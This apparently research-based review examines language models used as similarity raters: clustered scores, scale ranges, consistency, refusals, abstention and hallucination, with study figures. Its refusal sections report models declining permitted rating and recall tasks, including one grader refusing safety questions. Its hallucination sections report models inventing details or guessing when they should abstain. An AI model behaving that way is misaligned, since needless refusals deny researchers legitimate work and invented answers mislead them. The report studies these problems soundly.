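### Scores at the edges of the bands

A model scoring similarity from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the numbers on the scale. In Aksoy and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, 78% of GPT-4o's scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the numbers on either side of the boundaries between the bands. When Gemma 4 used the STS descriptions, it gave nearly half of the negations a 66, the highest score in the band for "roughly equivalent" documents.

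Scores can cluster like this on other tasks too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, scores much cruder than the coherent legal analyses it wrote to justify them.

Clustered scores are risky to use with a cut-off. If many pairs score exactly 75, choosing "at least 75" rather than "more than 75" can change the results a great deal. Small changes in the input can also cause large jumps. Adding unrelated context raised GPT-4o's mid-range scores for negations from about 50 to about 75, a whole band. Researchers should therefore check how often each score occurs before choosing a cut-off.

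Removing the descriptions of the bands eliminated most of Gemma 4's position bias, but it also made negations and conjunction swaps harder to tell apart.

### The range of the scale

Li and colleagues tested whether the range of numbers affects agreement between people and models. Their twelve students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The human comparison used 25 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark and 25 items from each of five other tasks, such as judging toxicity or the quality of a summary. The table compares the average of the students' ratings with the average of the models' ratings:

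| Scale | ICC on sentence pairs | Average error on sentence pairs, as a share of the scale | ICC on all six tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.905 | 10.2% | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.878 | 11.4% | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.928 | 8.7% | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale because it gave the best overall agreement across the six tasks. For the similarity task alone, the 0–100 scale did best on both measures.

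Both results are uncertain. With 25 pairs, an ICC of 0.905 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.79 to 0.96, if treated like an ordinary correlation. Resampling the pairs would better test the differences between the scales.

Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison for two models at four temperatures, the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. The 0–5 scale was the best of the three in five of the eight cases, tied for best in one, and did worse than the 0–100 scale in two. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78, with no steady trend as the temperature rose. This variation looks random, and it is larger than the difference between scales.

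The weak result for the 0 to 10 scale may also be due more to a few of the raters than to the scale. Across all six tasks, the male students' agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.751 on the 0 to 10 scale. For the female students, it fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0 to 10 scale, but the women did not. With six people in each group, one or two men who used that scale unusually could have caused the whole difference.

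Raters could use fractions, so the results may not apply to studies that allow only whole numbers, where a scale from 0 to 5 has just six possible ratings.

### Why the pooled figures mislead

The ICC for all six tasks together is 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, but the average of the six separate ICCs is 0.72. Three tasks have ICCs above 0.86, and the other three have ICCs between 0.52 and 0.58. The pooled ICC is higher because it also rises when a model gives higher scores on the tasks that usually get high ratings.

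Suppose people rate three summaries 3.5, 4 and 4.5 for quality, and rate three short texts 0, 0.5 and 1 for toxicity. A model gives every summary a 4 and every text a 0.5. Its scores don't vary within either task, so its ICC is 0 on each. Pooling the six items raises its ICC to 0.98, because most of the variation is then between the two tasks.

Pooling results across tasks can also hide which scale is best for a given task. The scale from 0 to 5 did best on four of the six tasks, 0 to 100 did best on sentence similarity, and 0 to 10, the worst choice overall, did best on answers to open-ended questions. A researcher who rates similarity should use the results for similarity, even though they come from fewer items than the pooled results.

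More unusual scoring ranges have larger effects, at least when models grade answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on 13 ranges and converted all the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. On one set of difficult prompts, the average converted grade was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a range of 0.74 to 1.48. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, more than 80% of converted grades differed by over 10 points from those with the 0 to 5 range. The model was probably giving round numbers such as 7, which converts to only 80 out of 100 on that range.

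Part of the effect may be chance. On those same prompts, the range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 28.8% of grades by more than 10 points in one of the paper's analyses and 13.8% in another. Few people would choose such a range. Changing from a 0-to-5 scale to a 0-to-10 scale moved between 5% and 20% of grades by more than 10 points, depending on the questions.

### Rating the same pair twice

Aksoy and colleagues' experiment directly tests whether models give the same pair the same similarity score twice. One-sentence passages have no context, so for these the runs with related and unrelated context sent the models identical pairs. Depending on the model, the two scores matched for 19% to 70% of pairs and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, equivalent to about 0.1 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A five-point gap between two pairs may therefore mean nothing, although an average over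 hundreds of pairs is much more stable.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on other tasks, with the same prompts and settings. In one task the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, and in another they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the three runs agreed. The accuracy figures are for the summary task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

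| Model | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority vote of three | Accuracy without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same answer every time. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs, though they conclude that it hurts accuracy. Their more useful finding is that taking a majority vote over several answers raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

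These low alphas probably exaggerate how inconsistent models are when they rate similarity, because a similarity rating can shift slightly, while a yes-or-no answer can only stay the same or reverse. Consistency also depends on the task. Li and colleagues compared each model's ratings of the same items on the three scales, a stricter test than repeating one scale. Mistral 7B's ICC was 0.94 on sentence pairs but only 0.48 on answers to open-ended questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.92 and 0.68. Some of this difference arises because sentence pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, which spreads the ratings widely and raises the ICC. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also consistent when Zhang and colleagues had it rate similarity under a condition.

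Higher consistency is possible with a different way of collecting the ratings. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, had GPT models rate metaphors such as "Sarcasm is a knife" for how familiar, how easy to picture and how understandable they were. They set the temperature to 0 and allowed only one token, the short unit of text that a model produces at each step. They then averaged the three likeliest ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave probabilities of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to a 3 and 0.037 to a 1:

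2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

Ratings from two sessions correlated at 0.97 or more for each combination of model, language and quality. When Mangiaterra and colleagues used GPT-4o mini on the ChatGPT website, the correlations were between 0.66 and 0.91. They attribute the difference to the temperature, which users of the website cannot set. The weighting must also have made the ratings more consistent, because it replaces a single rating with an average of likely ones.

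The same method could make similarity scores more consistent and less clustered, but the study did not test this. Its three models, all now old, rated one short expression at a time. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the model must answer immediately, so it cannot first do the kind of reasoning that improved ratings of word pairs.

### Consistency and accuracy

A model can give nearly the same ratings every time and still match human ratings poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models each rated the quality of 300 answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34, though the raters agreed closely with one another. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were also 23 points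 too high on average.

High consistency may even result from crude scoring. A model that gave every pair a 3 would be perfectly consistent, but its scores wouldn't distinguish similar texts from different ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two grades for the 15 Thai essays. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where models judged whether other models' answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, it repeated 94% of its scores exactly over three runs, but its agreement with the second judge was only moderate (alpha = 0.627).

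A model that rates texts consistently may still be influenced by how the scale is numbered. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate texts on an ordinary scale and then on a reversed one, where 1 means excellent. They converted the reversed ratings back and compared them with the originals. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 gave the same rating in 97.7% of cases when it repeated the ordinary scale, but in only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 was less consistent on the ordinary scale, at 86.2%, but reversing the scale affected it less, lowering the figure to 81.9%.

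Inconsistency between runs limits how closely a model can agree with human ratings. If two runs correlate at ρ and the variation between them is random, one run's correlation with human ratings cannot exceed √ρ, which is 0.81 when ρ is 0.66. Higher consistency raises this limit, but a consistent model can still agree poorly with people. In Mangiaterra and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's familiarity ratings for Italian metaphors correlated at 0.98 between sessions but at 0.20 with human ratings.

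The less consistent method can be more accurate. When GPT-4o mini rated how easy English metaphors are to picture, its ratings from the website correlated at 0.66 between sessions and 0.56 with people's ratings. With the temperature at 0 and the weighted average, the correlations were 0.98 between sessions and 0.42 with people's ratings. With only 50 metaphors, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

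Averaging repeated runs would help the website's scores much more than the weighted ratings, which contain almost no random variation to remove. The formula for averaging several models also works for several runs of one model. With five runs, the correlation with human ratings would rise from 0.56 to about 0.66 for the website and stay at 0.42 for the weighted ratings. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that a model makes every time, so LLaMA-3-8B's scores would still be about 23 points too high.

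## When do models refuse to give a rating or an answer?

Recent models seldom refuse to rate a text. In a test with 5,990 social media comments from a hate speech data set, seven of nine models rated every comment. Refusals are far more common in some other tasks, reaching 99% for one model version. When information is missing, however, the usual problem is that models answer when they should decline.

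### Four causes of refusal

| Cause | Example with a similarity rating | Is it right to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | The second text is empty | Yes |
| The content is offensive or sensitive | Both texts are racist insults | Rarely |
| The model says it has no opinions or can't do the task | "As an AI, I don't have views on how similar texts are" | Only if it really can't do the task |
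| A filter or technical limit stops the output | The reply reaches its maximum length before the number | No, because this isn't a judgment about the pair |

A model rarely lacks the information it needs to rate similarity, because the task is to compare the two texts as they stand. It should not decline to rate the nest pair for lack of context, since the human raters had no more context than the model. Declining would be reasonable if one text were cut off, or if the model had to compare the colours of two bulls and only one sentence gave a colour.

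Offensive content is a poor reason for a model to refuse to rate how similar two texts are, though it is a good reason to refuse to write something harmful. A researcher who asks for a rating of two insults already has both, and a number from 0 to 5 adds nothing harmful. Having no opinions is also a poor reason to refuse, because the model only has to apply the written definition of each point on the scale.

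The wording of a refusal does not always reveal its cause. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. When the models replied without complying, they cited ethics in 70% of cases, their rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%, and gave no reason in 23%. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

### Missing information

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of unanswerable question: those that leave out a necessary detail, those about a text that doesn't contain the answer, and those to which nobody knows the answer. In all three cases the model should decline or ask for more information, which researchers call abstention.

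In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets that include unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not stated. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly zero on a set of medical questions to nearly 100% on a set of questions with no known answer. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

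Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training a model to reason step by step made it abstain 24% less on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but left it out of the final answer. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

These models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary detail. Models sometimes detected that the detail was missing and still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when their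 answers do not reflect this.

Telling a model to ask for missing details does not always work. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition on answering questions from documents. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 on answerable questions and 0.79 on unanswerable ones, but only 0.34 on questions that were too vague or had several meanings. Models tended to assume one plausible meaning and answer on that basis, even when the prompt told them to ask.

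An explicit option to decline may work better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the context from 100 multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question," which the prompt also pointed out. GPT-5.5 chose this option for 83 questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 85, and they answered the rest. The questions and models differ from those in the other studies, so the option may not explain the whole improvement.

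A high abstention rate does not show that a model recognises missing information. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on questions about Arctic science, with the correct answer either among the options or replaced by a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the questions when the correct answer was there and 74.1% when it was not. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised the abstention rate by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for only two models. Some refusals may still have been sensible when the correct answer was there, because a model that doesn't know the answer should not guess.

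A model that refused whenever the text was incomplete would also lose many correct answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, mostly because they already knew the answer or could guess it.

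The models abstained less often when they received documents along with the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Abstaining less is reasonable when the documents contain the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents did not contain it.

None of these experiments tests similarity rating. The closest is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which models graded texts against written criteria and could abstain. Most of the language models' abstentions were on one set of chatbot dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned how well the chatbot recovered from errors, probably because some dialogues contained no errors. The format that asked for a numerical score did not let models abstain, so it could not reveal such cases, and a similarity prompt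 that accepts only a number has the same weakness.

### Ratings of offensive comments

In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models answered ten questions about each of the 5,990 comments, such as how insulting or violent it was, mostly on five-point scales. Kimi K2.5 refused 104 comments (1.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 44 (0.7%). The other seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused none. The models judged single texts instead of comparing two, and they chose lettered options instead of giving numbers.

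A smaller test with 70 comments covered 33 models, including several versions of Claude:

| Version | Comments refused, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 (11.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (1.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |

The drop from eight refusals with Sonnet 4 to none with Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes between the Opus versions could be. A model that refuses none of 70 comments could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of the 70 comments but had a refusal rate of 0.7% in the larger test. At that rate, it would refuse none of 70 comments about 60% of the time.

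Models that grade other models' answers can also refuse on sensitive topics. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) used Claude to grade answers written in Portuguese. Claude refused to grade answers to two of the six safety questions, whatever the answers said, so the average safety score came from the other four. The original report did not mention this.

### Recalling questionnaires

The 99% refusal rate comes from a different task. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested whether models had memorised well-known psychological questionnaires. They gave a model a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asked for the item's exact wording. The models did not fill in the questionnaire or rate anything in this part of the study.

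| Version | Personality (BFI-44) | Moral views (MFQ) | Values (PVQ-40) | Dark traits (SD-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 99.0% | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 14.4% | 41.1% | 16.0% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.2% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 98.6% |

GPT-4.1 never refused, but its answers on the moral questionnaire usually had the wrong wording. A second model rated how similar each answer was to the real item, from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar), and GPT-4.1's answers averaged only 2.06. GPT-4o refused 99% of the time, and many of those refusals may have been right, since a model that doesn't remember an item should say so.

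GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 on the personality questionnaire, although GPT-4.1 would look better if judged by refusal rate alone. GPT-5 refused 14.4% of requests and its other answers averaged 5.74, while GPT-4.1 refused none and averaged 1.92.

### Medical questions

Refusals were rare in *HealMed* (2026), where models answered medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused in 0.44% of its 3,600 responses, GPT-5.4 in 0.06%, o4-mini in 0.03% and Gemini-3-Flash in none. Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so an English-only test would have missed them.

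HealMed counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Han, Song and colleagues also counted deflections and replies such as "I don't have enough information." This difference in definitions cannot explain most of the gap between GPT-4o's refusal rates of 0.44% and 99%. GPT-4o also refused none of the 70 offensive comments. The task evidently matters a great deal, so researchers should measure refusals on the texts and prompt they plan to use.

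### Filters and technical failures

A service may block a request before the model replies, as happened to 2% of the requests in Li, Wang and colleagues' study. Refusals may also depend on which service a researcher uses to reach the model. In Sachdeva and Boudol's smaller test, Kimi K2.5 refused five of 70 comments when they used it directly and none when they used OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many models. The difference could be due to chance with such small numbers, but recording the service as well as the model version takes little effort.

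Ratings can also go missing without any refusal. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), models graded the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach, and each was supposed to return 8,400 scores. Granite 4.2 failed to return seven. Gemma 4's missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts, so ignoring them would leave a researcher with less evidence about long texts. Trying again or raising the length limit may recover such scores, but a refusal based on missing information should stay recorded as a refusal.

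### How researchers detect refusals

If the prompt asks for a single number, replies without one are easy to find. Extracting the first number from each reply is riskier, because it would record the refusal "I can't rate these texts on a scale from 0 to 5" as a rating of 0.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to detect refusals in longer replies: searching for typical phrases, using a classifier (a small program trained to recognise refusals) and asking a second language model.

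| Method | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am sorry" | Misses refusals in other words and flags "I cannot call these equivalent, so I give them a 3" |
| Classifier | May miss kinds of refusal that were not in its training data |
| Second language model | Costs more, depends on its prompt, and may refuse to judge offensive replies |

Lists of refusal phrases also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. A search for "sorry" would therefore miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals. Models also sometimes say they won't do a task and then do it, and a phrase search would count these responses as refusals.

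A second model handles such cases better but still makes mistakes. In Li, Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 agreed with people about whether a model had complied fully, partly or not at all in 95 of 100 replies. It refused to classify 0.5% of the full set. Kirichenko and colleagues' much smaller detector was 88% accurate.

Even 95% accuracy is too low to measure a rare event directly. The measured refusal rate is:

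measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector finds, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. If r is 0.5%, s is 95% and f is 5%, the measured rate is about 5.5%, eleven times the true rate. In 1,000 replies, the detector would find nearly all of the five refusals but also flag about 50 ordinary answers. Reading the 55 flagged replies would remove these false alarms. Goh and colleagues recommend checking any detector against human labels.

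The measured refusal rate also depends on how a refusal is defined. Kirichenko and colleagues count replies with caveats or partial answers as abstentions, and the detector prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes replies stating that a question has no single objective answer. Under these definitions, "There is no single right answer, but I'd say 3" might count as a refusal, although it contains a usable rating.

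### Coverage and accuracy

Refusals lower a model's coverage, which can change which of two versions looks more accurate. Suppose two versions of a model rate 100 sentence pairs from 0 to 5:

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs rated | 80 | 100 |
| Ratings that exactly match the human one | 56 | 60 |
| Accuracy on rated pairs | 56/80 = 70% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 56/100 = 56% | 60/100 = 60% |

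Version A leads by ten points if the researcher leaves out the refused pairs and trails by four if they count as errors. The two figures are linked by a simple formula:

accuracy on all pairs = coverage × accuracy on rated pairs

For Version A, this is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The 70% figure is useful if people will rate the other 20 pairs, and the 56% figure is useful if nobody will. Counting refusals as errors slightly favours a model that guesses. If Version A rated the 20 pairs at random, it would match about three of them and reach 59%, even though those ratings would be worthless. With only 100 pairs, the four-point gap could also be due to chance.

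Neither figure shows which version is better on the same pairs. Version B may have matched 58 of the 80 pairs that Version A rated and two of the other 20, which would put it ahead on those 80, at 72.5% to 70%. Or it may have matched 50 of the 80 and ten of the other 20. Version A would then be better on the pairs it rates, and using Version B only for the pairs Version A refused would give 66 matches, more than either version alone.

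When a model answers very few requests, its average score can be meaningless. In the test of the moral questionnaire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect average similarity of 6.00, but it answered only three of 96 requests. If each refusal counted as a 1, the lowest score, its average would be 1.16, below GPT-4.1's 2.06.

Researchers can also choose the coverage, which is the share of questions that get an answer. Joren and colleagues combined a model's stated confidence with a separate judgment of whether the context was sufficient, and withheld answers whose combined score fell below a cut-off. A higher cut-off gives fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct. At a given coverage, this method usually did at least as well as using confidence alone.

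High overall coverage can hide frequent abstention on one kind of item. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and models rated clinical answers and could choose "Abstain". The researchers calculated abstention rates separately for four levels of physician-judged difficulty. One level had only 800 of each model's 19,000 ratings, so a model could abstain on that entire level and still have 96% coverage overall.

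### How refusals distort correlations

Leaving out refused pairs can change a correlation even if the model is equally accurate on every pair. Suppose people rate six pairs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 0, 3, 2, 5 and 4, so it is always one point off.

| Pairs in the calculation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.83 |
| Without the pairs that people rated 2 and 3 | 0.88 |
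| Without the pairs that people rated 4 and 5 | 0.60 |

Only the spread of the remaining ratings differs, since the average error is one point in every case.

The distortion is greater if the model refuses pairs that it would have rated badly. Suppose people rated six pairs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model would have rated them 0, 1, 4, 1, 4 and 5. The correlation for all six pairs is 0.80, but it rises to 1 if the model refuses the two middle pairs. The model then appears to agree perfectly with people because it rated only the easy pairs.

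A researcher can compare two versions by calculating each version's correlation with the human ratings on only the pairs that both versions rated. This removes the advantage of refusing hard pairs, but the result applies only to the pairs that remain. The human ratings of the refused pairs show which part of the scale is missing. A measure of difficulty, such as how much people disagreed about each pair, can show whether the model avoided the hard ones.

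## When do models invent details, and how does that affect similarity ratings?

Models tend to invent details, which researchers usually call hallucinations, when they lack a fact and answer anyway. In one test of factual recall, current models did this on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly, depending on the model. Similarity scores often fail to reveal an invented detail because an answer with one wrong name or number can look almost the same as a correct answer.

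### Three places where invention enters

A model can invent a detail in an answer it writes, in its reason for a rating, or in background knowledge it adds to make two short texts comparable. These made-up examples show one of each:

| Place | Texts | Model's output | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Source: "The trial ran at three hospitals and found no benefit." Reference answer: "It found no benefit." | "The two-year trial found no benefit." | The length of the trial |
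| Reason for a rating | "A man sits on a bench with a guitar" and "A man plays a guitar" | "4, because both men are playing" | The first man's playing |
| Added background | "Staff at St Anne's Hospital went on strike" and "Hospital staff in Leeds went on strike" | "5, because St Anne's is in Leeds" | The hospital's location |

In the guitar example, the rating of 4 might match the human rating even though the reason is false, so agreement statistics would not reveal the invented detail. In the strike example, the invented detail changes the rating. A rater who doesn't know where St Anne's is would probably give the pair a 3, because an important detail differs.

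Raters sometimes need to add background, such as the fact that a hat-trick means three goals, and the 5 for the strike would be reasonable if St Anne's really were in Leeds. A researcher can check a stated reason against the two texts but needs another source to check any added background.

Some instructions leave the model to fill in missing details. Zhang and colleagues told their models to compare approximate quantities when exact counts were not possible. That works for "a couple" and "a crowd", but "people in a park" gives no quantity, so any number the model assumes is a guess.

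### Why similarity scores miss a wrong detail

Suppose the reference answer is "The trial enrolled 240 patients in 2019." The word-overlap measure that served as the baseline for the STS competition gives these scores:

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial enrolled 420 patients in 2019" | 6/7 = 0.86 | No |
| "In 2019, 240 people joined the study" | 4/7 = 0.57 | Yes |
| "I don't know" | 0 | No answer |

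Human raters might give the first answer a 3 on the STS scale but no credit for factual accuracy.

Embedding models recognise paraphrases much better, but they too often fail to detect a wrong number. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, attributes this to their training, which places texts close together if they share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are therefore placed close together as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Marín treats this explanation as a working hypothesis and has not proved it for every embedding model.

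In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 0.54 accuracy on a search task that depended on numerical details, where guessing would give 0.5. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, with an accuracy of 0.62, and did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two quantities was more closely related to how they were written than to their size. Such a model might rate "1.0 km" as more similar to "1.9 km" than to "999 m".

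Some invented details are easier to detect than others. Marín collected 212 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one written from memory by someone who didn't know the subject. One false answer about an American retirement account invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals but used only ordinary financial terms, so it stayed close to the correct answer. Another described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, which brought in words from a different part of biology and moved the answer further from the correct one. One person wrote all the false answers, so other people's inventions might follow different patterns.

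Marín also warns that most test sets contain false answers that a model wrote on request. These answers carry traces of the instruction, so a method that detects them well may be recognising their writing style.

### Experiments with false answers

*MedMeta* (2026) tested whether a similarity metric can distinguish true medical conclusions from false ones. Six models wrote the conclusions of research reviews from the original studies, from negated versions of those studies, and from memory. The paper compared these conclusions with reference texts using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings.

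The six models' average score was 0.842 with the original studies, 0.843 with the negated ones and 0.840 from memory. Four of the six scored slightly higher with the negated studies than with the originals, but no model's two scores differed by more than 0.010, about the size of the standard error.

The falsehoods in this experiment came from the material the models received, so the experiment shows how a metric scores false conclusions, not how often models invent them. BERTScore tends to give high scores to loosely related texts, so 0.84 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. But a metric that scores conclusions from reversed evidence as highly as the others is unlikely to detect a single wrong figure.

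Human raters often give lower scores than BERTScore does. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, BERTScore was higher than the human rating for 82% of pairs. Part of that gap may come from a difference between the two scales, since BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings of the metrics tested.

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, companies, tools and other named things. The models answered from memory and were invited to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. A second model compared each reply with a reference of 100 to 200 words and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that was not in the question and that a model could not easily guess.

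Li and Shi also calculated the cosine between each reply and its reference, but they left it out of their main score because fluent inventions scored as if they were real knowledge. The second model made this mistake much less often. When the researchers asked about people and tools that did not exist, at most 2% of replies earned credit. The figure was 6% for non-existent papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what a paper is about. Since the judge was a model, the study does not show how far people would have lowered their ratings.

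Researchers still use embedding similarity to decide which answers are false. *BEACON* (2026), which trains a detector of invented answers, labels an answer correct if its cosine similarity to any reference answer exceeds 0.85. The paper acknowledges that this method can miss subtle factual errors. A detector trained on these labels may therefore learn to accept answers that contain such errors.

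### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing encourage models to guess. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to invent at least 20% of birthdays. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

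Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess's expected score equals its probability of being right, so even a guess with a 5% chance scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

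They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
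| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

The main objection is that models would still invent some details under any scoring rule. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical argument that every language model will give false answers to some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid invention entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing simple sums, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use, though. A general model has to estimate which questions it can answer correctly, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

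Human preferences also contribute to the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and developers train models on such preferences. Changing the tests would not remove that incentive. Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a survey of scoring rules, but these can't show how much less a model would invent if developers trained it under different rules.

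Guessing is sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, accepts the argument against guessing on factual questions but notes that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming. Guessing is also useful for most similarity ratings, because the model has both texts, the researcher wants its best estimate, and a rating that is one point off is still informative. Written answers are more like factual questions, and scoring them by how close they are to a reference answer rewards guessing even more than right-or-wrong scoring does. In the trial example, the wrong number scored 0.86 and "I don't know" scored 0.

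### How often current models guess

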